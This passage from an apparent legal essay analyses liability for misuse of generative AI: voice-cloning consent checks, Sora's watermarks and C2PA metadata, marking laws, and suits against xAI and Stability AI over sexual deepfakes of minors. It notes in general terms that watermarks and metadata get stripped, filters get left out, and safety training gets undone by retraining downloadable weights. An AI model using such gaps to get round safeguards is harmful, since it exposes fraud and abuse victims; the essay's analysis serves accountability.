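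A company can trace recordings to the accounts that made them without refusing any customers, but it must keep records of what customers say. This hardly matters for an audiobook studio, while someone who speaks through a clone all day would have every conversation with a doctor or a spouse stored on the company's servers. The company could delete those records sooner for customers whose medical need it had confirmed, though it could then trace less. Once the company has matched a recording to an account, it also has the specific knowledge required for an aiding-and-abetting claim.

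None of these checks covers what the clone is made to say. A filter that flags common fraud scripts could have caught the panicked-grandchild script in the Speechify test, whatever the customer had claimed about consent. It would also flag crime dramas and the recordings banks use to teach customers about fraud, so it might be better for a company to send flagged scripts to a reviewer than to refuse them automatically.

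### The advice to build protection in

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, addressed voice cloning in a 2023 post, *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*. According to JD Supra's summary, the FTC advises companies to consider foreseeable misuses while designing a product, take all reasonable precautions before release, and not sell the product if the risks are too high. The FTC calls warning customers about misuse "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors" and asks instead for durable, built-in features that others cannot easily remove. It also tells companies not to leave consumers to work out for themselves whether a voice is real.

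On this view, a ticked consent box is little more than a warning the customer has to click, while a live reading is a built-in safeguard if the company checks it.

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. According to the FTC's staff, the ban can cover a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its only purpose. A service that most customers use honestly does not meet that description, so the FTC's test for unfair practices fits it better. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. People whose voices a stranger clones cannot avoid the injury, since they may never have heard of the service. The dispute would be about whether the service's benefits outweigh the injury, as it is under the risk-utility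 test for design defects.

The Consumer Federation of America also accuses Speechify of deception, arguing that an unchecked script gives a false impression of safety. This claim is a weaker way to help fraud victims because Speechify showed the script to its customers, not to the people who receive ransom calls.

The 2023 post was never binding. The FTC (2025) repeated much the same advice in a January 2025 post, saying that companies need to assess and reduce downstream harm before and during the release of an AI tool, but its approach has since changed. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate fake customer reviews. It said that the original complaint did not meet the requirements of the Act and that the order burdened AI innovation. A voice-cloning company could cite that decision if the FTC accused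 it of supplying a tool that customers might misuse.

The FTC's impersonation rule covers people who pose as governments and businesses, so it does not apply to a caller who poses as someone's daughter. In 2024 the commission proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply the means while knowing, or having reason to know, that customers will use them for impersonation, but it has not finished this work. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition asking the agency to resume it.

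Private victims cannot sue under the federal Act, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. State attorneys general can enforce those laws whatever the FTC decides. In a negligence suit, a lawyer could offer the 2023 post as evidence that a careful company should have known by then that warnings achieve little. The company could answer that the FTC no longer treats makers of general tools as responsible for their customers' deceptions. A jury could reasonably give some weight to both arguments.

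### When a check is worth its cost

Whether a voice-cloning service acted unreasonably by omitting a consent check depends heavily on how much fraud the check would have stopped. In this example with invented numbers, a service makes 1,000,000 clones a year, and customers use 1,000 of them for fraud. Each fraud costs its victim $5,000, for a total loss of $5 million. A consent check would cost $1 million a year to run, and honest customers who abandon the service because of it would lose $2 million worth of use. The full cost is $3 million, so the check is worthwhile only if it stops more than 60% of the fraud.

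| Share of fraud stopped | Losses prevented | Full cost of the check | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2 million | $3 million | –$1 million |
| 60% | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |
| 80% | $4 million | $3 million | $1 million |

Omitting the consent check is careless in the case shown in the last row but sensible in the first, and nobody can tell which row applies without measuring how well the check works.

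Measuring how well a consent check works takes many attempts. Suppose an expert tries to get past the check 20 times and it blocks 14 attempts, or 70%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, which is too wide a range to show whether the check is worth its cost. If it blocked 700 of 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to about 67% to 73%, and the plaintiff would have a strong case.

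Even then, the share of attempts the check blocks differs from the share of fraudsters it stops. If people can try again after a refusal, and each try independently has a 70% chance of failing, only about 34% of those who try three times will fail every time, well below the 60% the check needs. Suspending an account after one failure would bring the figure closer to 70%, but it would also lock out more people with bad microphones.

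Fraudsters can also move to another service or a downloadable model. If the check stops 80% of fraudsters but a quarter of those it stops find a clone elsewhere, it prevents only 60% of the losses and breaks even. A plaintiff would object that every company could excuse itself by arguing that fraudsters would go to a competitor.

A better design can lower the threshold. Suppose the service adds a staffed route for customers who cannot speak and for heirs, which costs $200,000 a year and recovers half of the lost lawful use. The full cost falls to $2.2 million, and the check now needs to stop only 44% of the fraud. If there were 500 fraudulent clones instead of 1,000, the total loss would be $2.5 million, and even a perfect version of the original $3 million check would cost more than it saved.

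Companies hold most of the figures a court would need, including how many attempts their consent checks block, how many customers abandon the check partway and how many complaints follow. Senator Hassan asked for the same information in several of her questions. A company that had never measured its check would struggle to prove that a better one would have cost more than the harm it prevented.

### Whether common practice sets the standard

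A company that relied only on a ticked box to prove consent would point out that its competitors did the same, which was broadly true in the first half of this decade. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* describes a June 2024 check of eight platforms, most of which did little or nothing to confirm consent. In 2025, four of the six products in the Consumer Reports test relied on a ticked box.

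American courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but it rarely decides the case. The leading decision is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale. Working radio receivers would have warned the crews in time to shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers then, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Doctors are the main exception. Courts usually judge them by what their profession accepts, but software companies have no similar claim to set their own standard.

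Custom deserves weight because it shows what experienced companies think is workable and gives newcomers some idea of what the law is likely to require. It is most persuasive when the people at risk are also the customers, who can reject a dangerous product or pay extra for a safer one. But the people at risk from voice cloning are mostly strangers to the company. A service loses no sales if it fails to protect Del Mastro, and it may lose some if it makes her caller read a sentence aloud, so competition gives these companies little reason to adopt the right safeguard on their own.

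The custom also varied between companies. Descript was already asking for a spoken statement of consent in early 2025 while selling to similar customers, which makes it hard for a rival to say that the step was impractical. The rival could still say that Descript mainly serves people who edit recordings of themselves and can easily read a sentence aloud, whereas its own customers translate films whose actors are unavailable. That is a fair argument for an exception reviewed by staff, but it doesn't explain why the rival's other customers faced no check.

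As more companies adopt real checks, those without them will be in a weaker legal position, because falling below an industry's safety practice is strong evidence of carelessness. This gives a company some reason to discourage its competitors from improving, although the first to adopt a safeguard gains a better defence. A company may also try to protect itself by contract. Hassan's last question to ElevenLabs was whether its agreements say who is liable for misuse. Such a clause might let the company recover money from a business customer, but it cannot bind a fraud victim who never signed the agreement.

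A court would judge each clone by what a reasonable company would have known at the time. When Carpenter made his clone in January 2024, ElevenLabs could have argued that the industry was young and that few competitors did more to verify consent. For a clone made now, a service that relies only on a consent checkbox would have to explain why it kept that system after Consumer Reports published tests showing that it did not prevent unauthorized cloning.

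## Sora and the marking of synthetic video

A developer can check for consent before a user copies a person, and can mark its model's output so that people who encounter it later can tell it is synthetic. OpenAI used both measures for Sora 2, a model that generated realistic video with matching speech and sound from a written request. It released the model on 30 September 2025, along with an app in which users scrolled through one another's videos, much as on TikTok.

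### Safeguards at launch

According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), every video would carry a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, a signed record of the file's origin in a format that an industry coalition maintains. The company also kept internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora.

The Sora app would not depict real people unless they had opted in through a feature that OpenAI first called cameo and later characters. People who opted in chose which other users could use their face and voice, could see every video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts, and could withdraw permission at any time. This is a much stronger safeguard than a checkbox where the user claims to have consent, because the person depicted controls the permission.

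Filters screened each request before generation and each video's frames and speech afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company tested them by collecting thousands of prompts from testers trying to get forbidden content, running them through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, and passing the results to the filters. The filters blocked 98.4% of the sexual videos that used a real person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones.

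Those figures could help Jane Doe in her suit against xAI, because OpenAI published them about three months before Grok made the image of her. xAI would answer that OpenAI ran the tests itself and that real users can keep trying after a refusal.

OpenAI conceded that filters cannot easily detect some deception because it depends on context. The same clip of a mayor ordering an evacuation is harmless in a drama but dangerous in a local Facebook group. OpenAI offered its marks as a further protection against such deception.

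### Seven months of Sora

OpenAI's marking of Sora videos had gaps from the start. *OpenAI's Sora*, from NewsGuard, reports that people could remove the visible watermark. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that videos its author downloaded had no C2PA metadata, and that subscribers paying $200 a month could download videos without the visible watermark. This was one user's check, and OpenAI's output did carry readable metadata by March 2026, when some social networks were detecting it.

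OpenAI deliberately left a bigger gap by promising marks only for its own products. The version of Sora it offered to other developers added neither a visible mark nor metadata, according to a *Washington Post* investigation recorded in the AI Incident Database, so a company building its own app on Sora could release unmarked video.

OpenAI changed some of the rules after the app launched. When users filled it with famous cartoon and film characters, the company said it would block any character whose owner asked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). In March 2026 it began letting users animate photographs of family and friends. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, users first had to attest that the people in the photograph had agreed, and these videos had stricter filters and a permanent visible watermark. For this feature, OpenAI had in effect replaced the opt-in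 with the user's attestation and relied on the filters to limit harm.

The Sora app closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI ended it because it used too much computing power, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), so the closure is not evidence that the safeguards failed or that lawsuits drove the product off the market. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring it back.

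### How the marks work

A visible mark needs no detector. It works for anyone who notices it and knows what it means, until someone removes it.

To add signed metadata, the developer's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of the finished file. The hash changes if anyone alters the file. The software puts the hash in a record with the name of the tool and the time, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key, so a detector needs only the file and a list of trusted signers. This check exposes an altered record, but if someone removes the record, nothing in the file shows that it is missing. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, C2PA acknowledges in its own explainer that people can remove the metadata.

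A hidden watermark is a pattern of changes that software makes to the picture or sound, each too small for people to notice. A detector programmed with the pattern checks for it. Ordinary editing damages some of the pattern, so the detector has to accept an imperfect match.

Suppose the watermark encodes 48 binary digits, and the detector reports a match when it reads at least 40 correctly. An unmarked video would match each digit half the time by chance, so the detector would wrongly flag about one in 600,000. If compression flips one digit in ten, the detector still recognises about 95% of marked videos. If heavier editing flips one in four, it recognises only about 12%. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those, but would also flag more genuine videos. Even with a threshold of 40 digits, a platform that checked 100 million genuine videos a day would wrongly flag about 165.

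Outsiders usually depend on the developer to check a clip for a hidden watermark, because the developer keeps the pattern secret. The same is true of fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of each output that the developer stores and compares with a suspicious clip. Developers can also combine these methods with signed records, so that if a file loses its record, a watermark or fingerprint can lead back to a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

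Under any of these methods, a video without a mark may still be synthetic, because many tools add no mark and people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave it out.

### What happens after an upload

The *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video to eight major social platforms. All eight stripped the metadata, and only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description. A test of one clip is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that posting a video can be enough to remove its signed metadata.

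Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran larger tests. In autumn 2025 it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

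The audits count labels, so a failure can mean that the tool added no mark, that the upload destroyed it or that the platform ignored it. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, by IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, attributes some of the failures to incompatible formats. Instagram recognised some of Meta's marked images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not look for that kind of mark. Pinterest read OpenAI's C2PA metadata but not Google's. Unlike a fraudster, Indicator wanted the labels to appear.

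Public detectors are no more reliable. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 companies that offer generative tools. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector, and that only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own tool. Asking a chatbot may be less reliable still. In a NewsGuard test that The Decoder describes, Grok failed to identify 30% of Sora videos as AI-generated even with the visible mark intact, and ChatGPT missed 7.5%. Gemini identified them all.

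### The marking laws

Marking is now a legal duty in the European Union and California. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to their output, and requires those who publish deepfakes made with such systems to disclose that they are artificial. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026), so that grace period has just ended. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that providers need not mark content that was circulating before August.

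A voluntary code of practice asks providers to use several layers of marking, and 82 companies and organisations have signed that part of it. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August. It originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users and required their providers to offer an optional visible label. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September, removed both the threshold and the label requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in the state must now embed a hidden disclosure in its images, video and audio, as far as is technically feasible. The text in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026) requires this disclosure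 to identify the provider, the system and the time, include a unique identifier, and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The provider must also offer a free tool for reading it.

The penalty is $5,000 for each day of violation, and only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. Until 2029, the act exempts systems designed mainly as assistive technology, which should cover many tools for people who have lost their speech.

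From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must look for this information, tell users about it and avoid knowingly stripping it out. That could raise Indicator's figures considerably. But the definition of a large platform excludes telecommunications services, so the phone company that carried Deborah Del Mastro's call would have no duty to check it for a mark.

### Matching the safeguard to the harm

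In early 2024 fraudsters impersonated the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup on a video call and obtained $25.6 million (Weslow 2026, *Deepfakes, Deep Claims*). The table compares that fraud with three other harms. Its ratings are rough judgements that assume the wrongdoer used a hosted service.

| Harm | Consent check | Content filter | Watermark or metadata | Account tracing |
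|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone fraud | High, if the speaker must take part | Partial: catches familiar ransom scripts | Very low: phones do not look for marks | Helps after the first fraud |
| Video-call fraud, as at Arup | High, if the person shown must take part | Low: a payment request resembles ordinary business | Low, unless the meeting software checks during the call | Helps after the first fraud |
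| Sexual images of real people | High, if the person shown must approve | High: the image itself reveals the problem | Low: the harm does not depend on belief | Some deterrence if accounts have real names |
| Political deception | High, but also blocks satire | Low: the same clip may be a joke or a lie | Highest here, if platforms show the label | Helps to correct the record |

Marking works best against political deception because the harm depends on viewers believing the clip, and they usually see it on a platform that could label it. In 2022, a fake video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and a prominent label would have made it ineffective.

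Arup's employee watched the fake live, so a label would have helped only if it appeared during the meeting. A consent check would have been more useful if the fraudsters used a service that had one. Arup could also have required employees to call the finance chief back on a known number before paying, which costs almost nothing and works whatever software the fraudsters use. A jury would probably assign more fault to a large company that skipped this step than to a frightened parent.

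### When everyone knows the image is fake

If Grok had stamped Jane Doe's image with a large notice that AI had made it, more than a hundred people would still have seen a sexualised picture of her. Many of them probably knew it was AI-generated anyway, because Grok's own account posted it in reply to a public request. The notice might have spared her some harm from anyone who took the picture for real, including an employer, but it would have done little about the humiliation.

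This matters for factual causation because, if Doe's lawyer relied on the missing mark, xAI could concede that leaving it out was careless and still owe her very little. The missing filter is a much better basis for her claim, since a working filter would have prevented the image. A mark would have changed almost nothing for South Carolina Roe, whose images nobody posted on X.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, whether real or synthetic, within 48 hours of a report, so a label isn't needed to have one taken down. Weslow notes that victims cannot sue under the act.

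Causation can be hard to prove even when the victim was deceived. Suppose an unmarked clip on a social network persuades someone to send money to a fake charity, and the victim sues the developer for leaving out the mark. A mark would have helped only if the platform had displayed a label and the victim had heeded it. On LinkedIn and Pinterest, which labelled 67% of Indicator's items, about three in four viewers would have to heed the label before a mark would more likely than not have protected any one of them. Instagram labelled too few items to meet that threshold even if every viewer heeded the label. The developer can therefore escape liability for omitting a mark because the platform would probably have ignored it.

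### Should compliance protect a developer?

A developer that marks everything as the law requires may want protection from private suits in return. Its best argument is that a marking statute specifies in advance what it must do, which negligence law often does not. This certainty is especially valuable to small developers, which California's act now covers.

American courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, and SB 1000 contains no clause changing that. I think the usual rule is right here. If an app embeds a perfect hidden watermark but lets anyone clone a stranger's voice, a complete defence would protect its developer from liability to Del Mastro even though the watermark could not have helped her. Compliance should count heavily against a claim that the developer ought to have marked its output better, but only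 a little against a claim that it ought to have refused to make the output.

A violation of the marking law could help some plaintiffs prove negligence. California presumes negligence when someone violates a statute and the violation causes a kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The legislature mentioned fraud and extortion among its reasons for SB 1000, so the presumption fits a ransom victim well. Doe would have to rely on the legislature's vaguer reference to "other malicious purposes". Both would still have to prove that the lack of a mark caused their harm.

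The EU's new product liability directive similarly excuses a producer when the law required the feature that made the product defective, but Article 50 of the AI Act does not require anyone to leave out a consent check.

One clause of SB 1000 might give developers a stronger defence, but only if it is read literally, and a narrower reading is more convincing. Under the clause, a provider may not make access to its system depend on personal information beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the act. Literally, this forbids a voice-cloning company to demand a passport, and perhaps even a recorded statement of consent, since marking a file requires neither. A company sued for failing to check its customers' identities could then argue that California had prohibited the check. But the clause sits among the privacy rules for the verification tool, and it concerns access to the system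 as a whole, so a company could let everybody in and ask for proof only when someone wants to copy a real person. The literal reading would also stop companies from asking for a payment card, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

The act also requires a provider that knows a licensee has altered its model so that it no longer complies to end the licence or send the licensee a formal notice within 72 hours. The provider does not have to monitor what licensees do, though, and a developer sued over a licensee's app will cite this as a sign that the legislature did not expect it to. But the exemption covers only the act's own rules on licensees, so a court could still ask whether a careful developer would have checked.

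## Licensed and downloadable image models: the suit against xAI and Stability AI

In March 2026 three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in federal court in the Northern District of California. Someone known to one of them had used an app on his phone to turn ordinary school and family photographs into child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which he traded online. Police arrested him in late December 2025. According to WPLN, he used neither the Grok chatbot nor X. The case against xAI therefore rested on the allegation that the app ran on xAI's model.

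In July the plaintiffs amended their complaint. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that two more women joined, one in Wyoming and one in Wisconsin, who say that adults used Grok itself on their childhood photographs. The amended complaint also added Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image generators, as a defendant. xAI keeps Grok on its own servers and sells access to it, while Stability AI publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download a copy and build an app on it.

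### Which model was in the app

The Tennessee plaintiffs now say that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. In March, their lawyers alleged that it relied on Grok. Both could be true, because an app can offer several models, but the plaintiffs will have to prove which model made which image.

The dates are a problem for the claim against xAI. The teenagers' *Class Action Complaint*, filed by different lawyers from Jane Doe's, cites a service that xAI announced on 28 January 2026 as evidence that xAI sells its technology to other companies. Police had arrested the app's user a month earlier, so if the app did run on Grok, it got access some other way. The app company's invoices would probably show whether it ran on Grok.

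If they don't, the plaintiffs might turn to *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters fired carelessly and a single pellet hit the plaintiff's eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. The plaintiffs would first have to show that both developers were careless, and the rule fits badly if the app might also have used a third company's model.

### The claims against xAI

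The plaintiffs' main federal claim is under Masha's Law, which lets people sue over certain child exploitation crimes committed against them as minors. They seek at least $150,000 for each violation, according to *Woman Claims Stepdad Used AI To Turn Photos Of Her* (2026). Because that sum is fixed, they avoid Doe's problem of putting a dollar value on distress. However, these crimes require knowledge, and xAI will say that its software made the images automatically and nobody at the company saw them. The plaintiffs answer that xAI knew what people were using Grok for. They say it had received direct reports of users altering photographs of real minors, and that Grok's system prompt told the model to "assume good intent" when a request mentioned teenagers or girls. A court would have to decide whether knowing that a system produces such images counts as knowingly producing each one.

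The design-defect claim looks simpler than the one in Doe's suit, because nobody has a lawful interest in the images a filter is meant to block. But a filter has to guess a person's age from a picture, so a cautious one will also refuse some lawful images of young-looking adults. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that a model able to sexualise adults "cannot be prevented" from doing the same to minors. That is too strong for a hosted service, which can check each image after the model makes it, but much closer to the truth for a downloadable model.

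In the Wyoming case, the plaintiffs also complain about what xAI did after it noticed the abuse. The woman's stepfather had used Grok to make about 7,000 images from one photograph. Federal law requires online companies to report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing the plaintiffs, xAI's February report included the original photograph but no generated images or IP address. Investigators repeatedly asked for the address and got no reply, which delayed the investigation for weeks. The firm also says NCMEC found 90% of xAI's reports to be of no practical use to the police.

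xAI has a partial defence here. NCMEC has itself acknowledged that many companies send thin reports because the law does not require more. Nor can a poor report in February have caused images that the stepfather had already made. But it could have given him more time to make and trade others, and it is good evidence of knowledge, since by then xAI had identified one account and one child.

xAI did not respond to a request for comment from NPR, the public radio network that produced Michigan Public's report. As of early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on whether any of these claims can proceed. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test Section 230. A separate proposed class action accuses xAI of reusing Grok's abusive outputs to train it, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor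 Says*.

### The claims against Stability AI

Stability AI did not run the app or see what its users typed, so the case against it concerns what it published. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that the company released the first version of Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included CSAM. A 2023 Stanford study had traced the problem to a dataset compiled by unsupervised web crawling. For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data. Users complained, one calling it "censorship", and the plaintiffs say that the company then loosened the restrictions to win them back.

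Stability AI says that its policy prohibits such material, that it has had "robust safeguards" since it took over development of the models in late 2022, and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong". The date matters because another company, Runway, published the widely used version 1.5. If the app's makers built on that version, Stability AI can say that the plaintiffs have sued the wrong company. If they built on a version released after version 2, the loosening becomes central to the case.

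Version 2 would then be unusually good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. Plaintiffs normally need an expert to describe a safer product that the company could have made. Here the company made and published one, so the argument would be about what lawful users lost because of the filter.

Michigan Public describes research by scholars at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and elsewhere, who found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. The plaintiffs' lawyers treat this as proof of motive. Stability AI could use the same finding to argue that the filter made the product worse. Both readings are open to doubt. Version 2 also changed the software that interprets prompts, which annoyed people who had been using artists' names to get a particular style, so the filter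 explains only part of its failure. And people who wanted sexual images had a reason to stay with other versions, which would lower version 2's share even if its filter had done nothing.

### What the developer controls after the handover

A developer that licenses a hosted model can require the licensee to check ages, keep logs and accept audits. More importantly, it can refuse to return an image. If the plaintiffs are right that every Grok image comes from xAI's servers, whichever app the customer uses, a filter on those servers would protect people from misuse of any of the apps, even if xAI never learned the customers' names.

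A licensor that hands over a copy of the model can still audit the licensee and sue for breach, but ending the contract doesn't delete the copy.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot audit the people who use it. Early versions of Stable Diffusion came with a separate program that checked each finished picture, but anyone running the model on their own computer could leave that program out. Only safeguards built into the weights reliably survive a download, and another developer can undo even those by retraining the model. The plaintiffs therefore treat the release itself as a design choice.

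### Precautions before release

To clean its training data, a developer has to remove any actual abuse material, which it cannot lawfully hold anyway. It can find known files by comparing its images with NCMEC's hash lists, but it needs other software or human reviewers to find images that nobody has reported. A model that has learned from lawful adult images and ordinary pictures of children may combine the two, so the developer also has to remove most sexual images or else keep children out of the data. This second step is harder to justify to users, because either choice makes the model less useful for lawful purposes.

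The best recent evidence on whether this lasts comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text used to train a set of models, then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models given safeguards only after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

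That result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to images. A model that has never read about biology must learn a great many facts to become an expert, whereas an image model that can already draw people convincingly probably has much less to learn before it can draw them undressed. People also retrain image models on a large scale. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants that imitate identifiable people, almost all of them women. These variants had been downloaded close to 15 million times in total.

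Sharing weakens data cleaning further. If restoring what a developer removed cost $5,000, nearly everybody working alone would be put off, but once one person pays and posts the result, the next thousand get the model for free. The protection from cleaning therefore depends partly on the sites that host modified models. Unlike the original developer, these sites can see what people upload and take it down. Civitai, one of the largest, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. A developer can support such sites by reporting abusive variants, but it can't make every site cooperate, and taking a model down doesn't remove copies already on people's computers.

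Under American law, a tester who checks whether a model will produce CSAM commits a crime if it does, and there is no exception for safety work. Developers therefore have to test indirectly before release, for example by checking whether a model can make sexual images at all. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let authorised organisations test models directly. Until American law changes, a developer can reasonably say that it could not run the most informative test, but this doesn't excuse it from running the indirect ones.

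A developer can also release a model in stages. It might run the model on its own servers for six months, watch how people try to use it, and publish the weights only after fixing the problems it finds. Outside researchers would wait longer but still get the model. Licence terms are the weakest precaution because abusers ignore them, but they have some use. App stores and cloud companies can cite a breach as a reason to remove an app, and a developer that bans abuse in its licence is harder to accuse of encouraging it.

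### Whether the release itself is careless

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues against releasing such models without safeguards. According to the paper, a small number of models made most sexual deepfakes possible, and their developers had all trained them on web data containing pornography, published the weights and done too little to prevent misuse. The paper argues that the same thing is happening with video models. On this view, open publication alone does not cause the harm, and after several years of evidence about how people use unfiltered image models, a developer that publishes one in 2026 cannot claim to be surprised by the misuse.

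The opposing argument is that a publisher of free weights has no customers to charge for the risk and cannot enforce limits on use or tell an insurer how many copies exist. If it had to pay for whatever anybody later did to the model, it would sensibly keep every model on its own servers. The public would lose the benefits to research and competition that Ramakrishnan weighs in favour of open weights. The European Union's product liability directive partly reflects this concern by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

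Medical implants show that the worry is realistic. DuPont sold raw Teflon to Vitek, which designed and made jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of it. When the implants failed, patients sued DuPont. Courts generally ruled in DuPont's favour, but defending the suits cost it far more than the sales had brought in, and DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law to protect such suppliers from these suits.

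But this argument is strongest against liability for all later modification, which the plaintiffs don't need to establish. They can accept that Stability AI isn't liable for what others add to its models and still object to its leaving sexual images in the training data. An order to filter out those images would not stop anyone from publishing or studying model weights.

A better objection is that it may be too late to prevent the harm. Early versions of Stable Diffusion are already on many computers, so a careful release now prevents only the abuse that depends on a newer model's quality. A defendant can argue that an abuser denied the new model would have used an old one. This argument would help a developer publishing its first model today more than it would help Stability AI, whose own earlier releases may be among the alternatives.

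### Component suppliers and altered products

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and this made the product defective. DuPont was not liable for Vitek's implant, which contained its Teflon, because the Teflon was not defective and Vitek had designed the implant. A developer whose engineers helped an app company tune a model for undressing people would be liable on the second ground.

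The first ground matters more for most developers. The teenagers would argue that a model able to make these images from an ordinary photograph is defective even before an app company builds on it. Stability AI would answer that the model is a raw material like Teflon, with thousands of harmless uses. That comparison fails if the app's makers added only a menu and a payment page, because the dangerous ability then came from the model. The component argument is weaker still for xAI, because the plaintiffs allege that its servers produced the finished image and the app only delivered it.

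If somebody altered the model, the developer can also defend itself under the rules on modified products, which in New York have favoured manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the state's highest court cleared the manufacturer. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift that its maker had designed with a removable overhead guard. The filter that came with early Stable Diffusion resembles the forklift guard, because users could remove it without changing the model.

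In California and Tennessee, the two states whose law the plaintiffs are most likely to invoke, a manufacturer's liability for a modified product depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the modification. That is bad for Stability AI, because developers publish weights partly so that others can modify them, and by 2023 it was widely known in the industry that some people were modifying image models for sexual purposes. But the plaintiffs still have to show that the model was defective when the developer released it.

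A developer that removed sexual images from its data, tested the model and released it in stages should win if it is sued after an abuser retrains the model on his own collection of images. Anyone could have predicted that somebody would try this, but the only safer design left would have been not to publish the model, and courts rarely treat the sale of a useful lawful product as a defect in itself.

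If the developer left the sexual images in the training data and the app's makers only switched off the filter, the developer should probably lose, because the model could already produce the harmful images when it was released. The plaintiffs allege roughly this about Stability AI but have not yet proved it.

Liability is hard to assign when a developer releases a model trained on sexual images and somebody else then retrains it. Both contributed, and a jury would want to know whether the abuser could have made the images if the developer had filtered the training data. An expert could investigate by retraining a filtered model in the same way, using lawful images of consenting adults, and comparing the results. If the filtered model performed as well after an hour's work, the lack of a filter made little difference to this victim. If retraining took weeks and the model still performed badly,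 the developer's choice probably mattered, at least where the abuser was an amateur. The plaintiffs would need the app's actual model for the comparison, and its makers may be abroad or may have deleted it.

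## Meta's AI advertising tools and the Section 230 defence

xAI and the voice-cloning companies have another possible defence, which could end a suit before any court asked whether their designs were reasonable. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Congress wrote it with message boards and websites in mind. Courts have not settled how it applies to a company whose software produces the content, and some of the closest rulings so far concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

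### The three elements

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires a defendant invoking Section 230 to show three things. The defendant must provide an interactive computer service, a term that covers nearly any website or hosted app. The claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, usually by faulting it for failing to check, edit or remove material. The material must also have come from "another information content provider".

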